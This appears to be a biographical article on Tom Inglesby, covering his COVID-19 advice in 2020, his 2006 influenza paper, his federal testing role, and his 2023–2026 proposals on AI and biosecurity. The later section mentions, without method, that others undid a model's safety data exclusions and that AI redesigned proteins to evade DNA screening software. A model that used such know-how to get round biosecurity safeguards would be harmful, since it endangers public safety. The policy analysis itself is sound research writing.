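Inglesby spent 2020 advising officials from his post at Johns Hopkins. By April he was helping Larry Hogan, the Republican governor of Maryland, and the WHO's *Dr Thomas V. Inglesby* lists him as a member of the governor's COVID advisory committee. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Tom Inglesby* records his service on its National Commission on COVID-19 and Criminal Justice. Former attorneys general Loretta Lynch and Alberto Gonzales chaired the commission, which sought to reduce the epidemic's effects on the justice system.

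The Center's main proposal that spring was a large expansion of contact tracing, in which health workers find the people each patient may have infected and ask them to stay home. The Center wrote the plan with the association of state health officials and released it on April 10. Anita Cicero, the Center's deputy director, was a lead author. According to Global Health Now's *We Need an Army* (2020), the plan called for 100,000 additional workers and $3.6 billion, or $36,000 per worker.

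The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *A National Plan to Enable Comprehensive COVID-19 Case Finding and Contact Tracing* (2020) estimates that each infected person infects two or three others. If each infects three, a single case leads to more than 59,000 cases in the tenth round of spread (3¹⁰ = 59,049). If tracing and isolation prevented two of every three infections, the tenth round would contain one case.

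On May 13 Inglesby told a House subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis that states could reopen with the least risk once they met four conditions. The first was a fall in cases for 14 days (Inglesby, 2020, *Select Subcommittee on Coronavirus Crisis Hearing*). The others, according to Maryland Matters' *Md. Health Experts Offer Advice as House COVID-19 Panel Debuts*, were that hospitals could treat every COVID-19 patient adequately, states could test anyone with symptoms, and officials could isolate patients, trace their contacts and guide those contacts into quarantine. He repeated the figure of 100,000 tracers. Another speaker said the country needed more than 900,000 tests a day and was doing about a third of that.

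The last condition depended heavily on the first, because tracing works only while cases are fairly few. A week earlier, Inglesby's colleague Caitlin Rivers had testified that the country had 25,000 to 30,000 new cases a day, as it had throughout April (Rivers, 2020). At that level, each of 100,000 tracers would receive a new patient every three or four days. At the 751,000 daily cases of January 2022, each would receive seven or eight a day, with several contacts to call for each patient.

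### The 2006 paper on influenza

Inglesby had been much more doubtful about such measures in 2006, when governments feared that H5N1 bird flu would start a pandemic and federal planners were considering long school closures and other restrictions. In *Disease Mitigation Measures in the Control of Pandemic Influenza* (2006), Inglesby, Nuzzo, O'Toole and Henderson asked whether each measure would slow the disease, whether officials could carry it out, and what harm it would do. They distinguished isolation, which separates sick people from others, from quarantine, which confines people who may have been exposed but are not ill.

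| Measure | Judgment in 2006 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | By far the most important measure | A vaccine would take at least six months |
| Isolation of the sick, in hospital or at home | Probably the most important step after vaccination | Some 59 million workers had no paid sick leave |
| Antiviral drugs | Best use uncertain | Protecting one health worker through an epidemic would use enough to treat five to seven patients |
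| Hand-washing and covering coughs | Recommended | Common sense, though no data showed an effect on community spread |
| Quarantine of large groups | Drop from serious consideration | No supporting evidence; it would confine healthy people with the sick |
| Home quarantine of contacts | No basis for recommending it | Lost wages, danger to healthy relatives, and a heavy burden on health departments |
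| Travel limits and border screening | Not recommended | They had failed against influenza and SARS |
| Bans on public gatherings | "Inadvisable" as a community-wide policy | People would still meet in shops, churches and buses |
| School closures | Reasonable for 10 to 14 days, unwarranted for longer unless other meeting places also closed | Parents would miss work, and 29.5 million children ate school lunches |
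| Keeping three feet apart | Effect unknown | Impractical on public transport and in shops |
| Masks | Essential in hospitals, little evidence elsewhere | Surgical masks did little to stop small droplets, and N95 masks were scarce |

They based their case partly on the biology of influenza. A patient's contacts fall ill within two to four days, people can shed the virus for a day or two before they feel sick, and some never have symptoms. A historical review of American communities in the 1918 pandemic had found that only two, a remote mountain town in Colorado and a naval station on an island in San Francisco Bay, escaped serious illness and death. Both had cut themselves off for months.

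Computer models from the same period were more encouraging. *Strategies for mitigating an influenza pandemic* (Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues, 2006) found that no single measure would control an outbreak but that a combination could save many lives. It agreed that border restrictions would achieve little. Inglesby and his co-authors cited this work but gave it limited weight, because a model could not predict whether children kept out of school would stay home or gather at the mall. They also called it "speculative" that society would find a milder but longer pandemic easier to bear, an idea that became famous in 2020 as "flattening the curve".

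They expected a bad but manageable epidemic. Federal planners assumed that up to 30 percent of the population would fall ill, but over at least eight weeks in any one town. On these figures, no more than about 10 percent would be sick at once, so schools, shops and power companies could keep running if officials did not shut them. The paper ends with an "overriding principle" that communities cope best when "normal social functioning" is least disrupted.

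### The dispute over the paper in 2020

Opponents of lockdowns found this principle useful. AIER, a free-market research institute, reprinted the paper below an essay calling it a "masterful response" to a new fashion for closures. The essay credited the work mainly to Henderson, whose record on smallpox gave him authority, although Inglesby is listed first and Henderson last. Henderson had died before the pandemic, so he could not say whether he would have applied the principle to COVID-19.

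The critics read the paper correctly on several points. It did advise against long school closures and against closing public events across a community, and its warnings about hourly workers and school meals apply to any disease. It also contradicts Inglesby's later advice. In 2006 he and his colleagues saw no basis for quarantining patients' contacts, but in 2020 he made the ability to quarantine them a condition of reopening.

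Differences between the diseases explain part of this change. In early 2020, COVID-19 took about five days on average to pass from one person to the next, somewhat longer than influenza, which gave tracers more time to reach contacts before they infected others. Hardly anyone had immunity to the new virus. But it also spread before symptoms appeared, which had been one of the main reasons for doubting that anyone could contain influenza, and it was no deadlier than the worst case in the 2006 paper. That case was a death rate of 2.5 percent, as in 1918, while most estimates for COVID-19 were below 1 percent of everyone infected.

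The paper is weaker support for the claim that lockdowns could not work. For most measures, Inglesby and his colleagues had found little evidence of any kind, not evidence of failure. By May 2020 there was some new evidence, and Rivers told Congress that the "extreme efforts" at distancing were working, since new cases had leveled off or begun to fall in many communities. But these trends could not show how much of the change was due to government orders and how much to people's own caution. Inglesby and his colleagues had predicted in the 2006 paper that frightened people would avoid crowds without being told to.

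Inglesby's 2020 advice was mostly on how to end restrictions safely. Testing and tracing were meant to replace general closures, so that only people who were infected or had been exposed would be confined. This approach was closer to the preference expressed in the 2006 paper for keeping society open than its critics or defenders usually acknowledged, but it required far more tests than the country had.

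### Posts in the Biden administration

After the 2020 election, Inglesby joined Joe Biden's transition team, where he reviewed health department and COVID-19 policies. *Tom Inglesby, MD* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security) lists his next post, in 2021, as senior policy adviser on COVID-19 in the office of the secretary of health and human services. He started at the department that February, according to the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health (2022). He then moved to the White House COVID-19 Response Team as a senior adviser.

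Jeff Zients, who ran the response team, announced on January 12, 2022 that Inglesby would lead the federal testing program. In the White House transcript (2022), Zients described Inglesby as "previously" the Center's director, but he had not given up the job. Becker's Hospital Review's *White House selects Johns Hopkins epidemiologist as COVID-19 testing director* reported that he was on leave from Johns Hopkins.

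### Testing during the Omicron wave

The country was then near the peak of its largest wave of infections. The Omicron variant accounted for about 98 percent of cases, and people were struggling to find rapid tests, which give a result at home within minutes. Inglesby's task was to increase the supply of tests and get them to people for free. He and Zients described several programs for doing so in January and February.

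| Program | Quantity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Eight home tests per person per month, for 150 million people | From January 15 |
| Free tests by mail | 500 million planned, later raised to 1 billion | 200 million shipped by February 16 |
| Schools | 5 million rapid and 5 million laboratory tests a month | Announced January 12 |
| Community and rural clinics | 50 million home tests | About 9 million ordered by January 11 |
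| Uninsured people | $5 billion to cover testing | Already in place |

Households ordered the mailed tests, four per order, through a website or by telephone. Inglesby told Judy Woodruff, in PBS NewsHour's *COVID hospitalizations reach record high*, that the first 500 million tests would be enough for every household, so the government would not give anyone priority. By February 16 the Postal Service had shipped 50 million orders, about 85 percent of the initial orders, and it delivered 90 percent of packages within two days of shipping.

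The insurance rule covered more tests than manufacturers could supply. If all 150 million people had claimed their eight tests, they would have needed 1.2 billion a month, four times the 300 million available in December. The rule could make tests cheaper for people who found them, but it could not end the shortage. In February, Inglesby said that 50 to 60 million people had insurers that let them get tests free at the register. The others had to pay first and claim the money back.

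### Criticism and departure

The main criticism was that all this should have happened sooner. The Washington Times (2022) reported that senators had attacked federal health officials on January 11 for wasting months of possible test production in mid-2021, when infections were low. That evening, Woodruff pointed out to Inglesby that people had long been calling for more tests.

Inglesby answered that the supply of home tests had grown from 25 million in August to 300 million in December, as the Food and Drug Administration authorized new manufacturers, and that more companies were on the way. "We would like to go faster," he said. At a briefing on February 16, which the White House (2022) also published, he said the American market had no rapid home tests when Biden took office. He credited the growth to the administration, which had spent $3 billion on manufacturing, used emergency powers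 over industry and created a faster route to authorization.

Supply did grow, but Inglesby's figures also support the senators. Supply rose twelvefold in four months once the effort was under way, and he did not explain why it had been so low in August. The mailed tests were also late. By the time the 50 millionth order shipped, average daily cases had fallen to 147,000, about 80 percent below the level when Zients announced Inglesby's appointment. Inglesby was not in charge of testing during the summer lull, though he was already advising the health department on COVID-19.

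Inglesby tried to prevent the same thing from happening again. Companies have little reason to keep factories running when infections fall and people stop buying tests. At the February briefing, he announced a formal request to manufacturers for ideas for handling these swings in demand, fixing supply problems and expanding production in the United States. He also wanted home tests that blind and disabled people could use easily.

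By May 13, 2022, Inglesby was again speaking as the Center's director, on a School of Public Health podcast about what he had learned in government. He had been on leave from the university, so he had probably been expected to return. He discussed "test-to-treat" programs, which let people take a test and collect antiviral pills in a single visit, and the need for Congress to renew COVID-19 funding.

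## Work on AI and biological threats, 2023–2026

Inglesby's public work on AI appears to have begun on November 8, 2023, when he testified before a Senate health subcommittee. His testimony is the earliest entry in *AIxBio*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's dated list of its work on AI and biology. The National Academy of Medicine elected him a member in 2023, and he has chaired a World Health Organization advisory group on health and security.

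It is not entirely clear why Inglesby started working on AI in 2023. In late 2024 he told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that his group had always worried about misuse of the newest science and that AI was "a kind of continuation and an acceleration" of that problem. This is consistent with his 2002 warning to the Senate about cheaper and more powerful biotechnology, but it does not explain the timing. President Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI nine days before the hearing. Inglesby also told the senators that research teams outside government had briefed him on early studies that were "quite worrying", though he did not describe them.

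### Two dangers and two kinds of model

The hearing was about AI in health care, and Inglesby expected large benefits, including earlier diagnoses and faster drug development. But in his written testimony, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, he urged Congress to give priority to two dangers. AI could make it easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories. It could also help create entirely new biological threats capable of starting a pandemic.

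Inglesby thought two kinds of AI could contribute to biological threats. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from text and can explain methods to people who do not know them. Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. In the Cipher Brief interview, Inglesby associated language models mostly with recreating known viruses, and biological models with creating new variants that have no vaccine or drug. The division is not strict, because people can use the two together. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), which Inglesby co-wrote, noted early signs that language models can help people operate biological models for complex scientific tasks.

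Inglesby also worried about accidents. A model might predict that a certain virus would cause a pandemic, and a well-meaning scientist might then make the virus to test the prediction. He had opposed similar experiments in 2014.

### What he asked of Congress

Inglesby praised Biden's order as the strongest action any government had taken on AI, then asked Congress to fill three gaps in it.

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers, and synthesis screening means checking the orders for dangerous sequences and the customers for legitimacy. The executive order required only recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen, and Inglesby understood that the executive branch had no authority over other buyers. He asked Congress to let the health department extend the rule to everyone in the country and verify that suppliers and buyers complied. He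 also wanted an international agreement, because about 60 percent of the market for synthetic genes was outside North America.

He also asked for a rapid report on whether the order adequately addressed the worst biological risks. The order had commissioned several studies but did not require officials to send them to Congress or propose legislation.

His most ambitious request was for compulsory testing. The order required companies to report the results of any safety tests they ran on their most powerful models, but it did not require them to run any. It was also unclear what the government could do if a model failed. Inglesby wanted Congress to require tests of every model with serious biological risks, including those built by universities or individuals, and to have an agency audit them. The agency would then tell Congress what further powers it needed, such as the power to pause a model's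 development. He considered testing especially important before developers released a model openly, because nobody can recall it afterward.

### Which models to test

The Center's next papers tried to define which models needed testing. Inglesby was the last of ten authors, and the contact for correspondence, on a proposal that appeared in *Science* in August 2024. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, wanted a federal agency to have biological models independently evaluated before release and to impose safety measures where necessary. The rule would apply whether or not the developer had government funding, but only if a model met one of two conditions:

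- Its developers had trained it on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing power, for example more than 10²⁶ operations.
- They had used less computing power but especially sensitive data that few people could obtain, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread.

The *Science* proposal's example threshold of 10²⁶ operations was lenient. Biden's order had set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A biological model could exceed that threshold several hundred times over and still avoid testing under the proposal, unless its data were sensitive. In practice, the condition on data would probably have mattered more than the computing threshold.

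Evaluators would test whether a model could plausibly make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity and medicines. Because making such a pathogen would be dangerous, they could use harmless substitutes. For example, they might measure the percentage of steps that AI had fully automated in making a benign microbe. Officials would set the threshold in advance and start from a presumption of openness. Bloomfield and colleagues did not expect any existing model to pose a substantial risk by these measures.

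They were more worried about what happens after a model is released. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, then published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Within weeks, other scientists had retrained it on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a benign family, but the episode showed how easily outsiders could undo a developer's precautions.

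In November 2024 Inglesby and four colleagues published a comment in *Nature*, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer et al., 2024). It opened by describing tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers were studying how well OpenAI's GPT-4o helped people with standard laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive. The comment called for closer collaboration among governments, AI developers and biosecurity experts.

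The May 2025 paper by Pannu and colleagues went into more detail about what to test for. They advised against testing models on a fixed list of pathogens, because a list gives false reassurance and cannot cover new threats. They started from a 2024 US policy on laboratory research, which classifies experiments by their possible results. They proposed giving the highest priority to abilities that could lead to a pandemic, such as making a virus spread more easily among people or recreating an eradicated virus. Researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the listed abilities, which concerned evading immunity.

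Under the proposal by Pannu and colleagues, governments and developers would agree on standard tests, decide in advance what level of ability was unacceptable, and specify what to do when a model reached it. They proposed no threshold of their own but cited one that Anthropic had used, a 25 percent gain in accuracy on bioweapons questions compared with using Google alone. Anthropic had not disclosed the exact questions. A question-based test would not work for a model that processes only DNA, so evaluators would have to give biological models computational tasks instead.

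### Restricting data

Training a capable biological model takes data as well as computing power, and by 2026 the Center was concentrating on data. At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers had called for limits on the data that could give AI models harmful abilities. In February 2026, Inglesby and 11 co-authors developed this idea into a proposal to sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, published in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Inglesby did not co-author, defines the levels by what a model could learn from the data.

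| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data; no restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for virus families likely to infect humans |
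| 4 | How variants become more dangerous than known strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics |

Controls would become stricter at each level. For the most sensitive data, scientists would send their code to a secure computing system and receive only results that its staff had checked. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records.

There is some evidence that withholding data works. Two leading models, ESM3 and Evo 2, performed worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left viral data out of training. But when several of the companion paper's authors retrained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, its predictions about such viruses improved. One developer leaving out data therefore achieves little while the data are public, so the proposal would restrict data at the source. It would apply to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already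 online. According to the companion paper, some models also predict how well a virus will fare from genetic sequences alone. If future models can learn the dangerous traits that way, the levels will need revision.

Jassi Pannu, the physician who led several of the Center's AI papers, has done much of the public advocacy for these limits. She testified before Congress on AI and biosecurity in December 2025, and she and Bloomfield discussed the data proposal on an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), she said that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

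In June 2026 Inglesby, Pannu and three colleagues proposed intervening even earlier. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) called for reviewers to weigh a model's risks and benefits before anyone built it. Inglesby and his colleagues reasoned that developers often design a biological model for one purpose, so reviewers can judge its likely abilities from the plan. A lead scientist, funder or company would start a review if the model was likely to have a dangerous ability or would be trained on data at levels 1 to 4. Reviewers could recommend leaving out some data, limiting access or, as a last resort, not building the model. The process would be voluntary at first and become compulsory if it proved useful.

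Hanke and colleagues expected only a small share of models to need review. That is doubtful under the rule as they wrote it, because level 1 includes ordinary sequences from viruses that infect animals and plants. Developers train many general protein and genome models on large public collections that contain such sequences, so they would have to filter the sequences out or go through a review.

### Synthesis screening and current US policy

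Inglesby's 2023 request for universal synthesis screening has gained the widest support of any of his AI proposals. On June 3, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, former officials and DNA suppliers in an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organized the letter, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Inglesby among the signatories.

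The letter's proposals go further than Inglesby's testimony in some respects. They would also cover manufacturers of the machines that make DNA, and would have suppliers keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that passed the initial checks. But the letter proposes no restrictions on AI models or data, and states that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

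Inglesby and his co-authors had argued in *Science* in 2024 that screening was essential but insufficient. They were responding to two prominent biologists, David Baker and George Church, who had written that controlling the step from digital design to physical DNA would be enough because a design is harmless by itself. Inglesby's group replied that no country legally required screening and that skilled people could make dangerous sequences without ordering them whole. Baker also signed the 2026 letter, which shows that people who disagree about regulating models can agree on screening.

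Federal policy moved away from Inglesby's proposals on AI models in the same period. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the requirement to report large models. In May 2025 he ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy on dangerous pathogen research, which had recommended voluntary reviews of some computational models. Hanke and colleagues wrote that the replacement had not appeared, and they found no binding rules on the misuse of biological AI models in universities or industry. A survey they cite found safeguards in fewer than 1.5 percent of more than 1,100 such models.

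Two screening bills were before Congress in June 2026, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress About AI*. H.R. 3029, which the House Science Committee approved in April 2025, would create voluntary standards. S. 3741 would require the secretary of commerce to issue mandatory rules, which is much closer to what Inglesby wants. Later that month, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) cited the open letter when he wrote to the White House science office about AI and synthetic DNA.

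### Objections

Skeptics doubt that AI removes the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, laboratory skill. In *Virologist Opinions*, a set of 2025 interviews, many virologists doubted that general-purpose models could help novices plan experiments in detail, although they expected their views to change. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programs, said in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) that researchers needed to understand what biological models could do before governments regulated them.

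Inglesby has conceded part of this. He told The Cipher Brief that an untrained person with a chatbot was not his "dominant concern today", because "you still need the skills" to work in a laboratory. He worried more about governments with secret weapons programs, which already employ trained scientists. He also expected robotic laboratories to reduce the need for human skill. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the case for some of his proposals. A government could probably make its own DNA and train its own models, so screening and limits on American developers would do less to stop it.

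The evidence since then is mixed. The 2026 open letter states that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields, so the earlier doubts about what the models know now look weaker. Answering questions is still different from doing laboratory work, and the letter itself calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed". Hanke and colleagues describe research in which biological models redesigned proteins so that screening software missed them. However, the redesigned proteins were not active enough in the laboratory, and the software could be updated.

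Ouagrham-Gormley's objection applies more to restrictions than to tests, since tests are one way to get the knowledge she wants. Pannu and colleagues wrote that it would be "extremely informative" if tests showed that most biological models lacked dangerous abilities.

A University of Virginia academic argued in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) that limits on data could also slow useful research, especially at the start of an epidemic. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, and companies were choosing vaccine designs before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research on how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies might have fallen into level 3 or 4. Inglesby and his co-authors had anticipated this problem and suggested that expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak. The academic,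 who otherwise admired the proposal, replied that a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the virus was. An automatic exception would address this better than one that required a panel's approval.

The same academic pointed out in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that universities reward scientists for publishing their code and models openly, and that running a controlled service costs money for years. This criticism addressed a separate proposal by NTI, a nonprofit security group, but it applies equally to the access controls that Hanke and colleagues recommend. They acknowledge that lead scientists might not report their own models if they could lose resources or funding after a review, and that slow reviews could drive work to places with weaker oversight.

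Others would put more effort into defense. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* called for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and drugs, along with safeguards on models. Inglesby also favors this work. He has estimated that AI in the life sciences could be 98 or 99 percent beneficial if governments manage the rest. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* (Adalja, Pannu and Inglesby, 2026) argued that the main obstacle to faster drugs and vaccines was scattered data, which companies, universities and government agencies keep in separate systems. It proposed that national laboratories help bring the data together, with access controls for only a narrow subset.

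However, defense and restriction can conflict. Adalja and colleagues supported a federal network of automated laboratories to produce data for AI, but Inglesby had warned in 2024 that such laboratories might one day make it possible to create dangerous viruses with little human involvement. Data that help a model predict how a virus will escape a vaccine can also help vaccine designers prepare for that escape. Better defenses also cannot fully replace prevention. The international vaccine coalition CEPI, whose program Adalja and colleagues present as a model, aims to develop a vaccine in 100 days, and a new virus could spread widely in that time.
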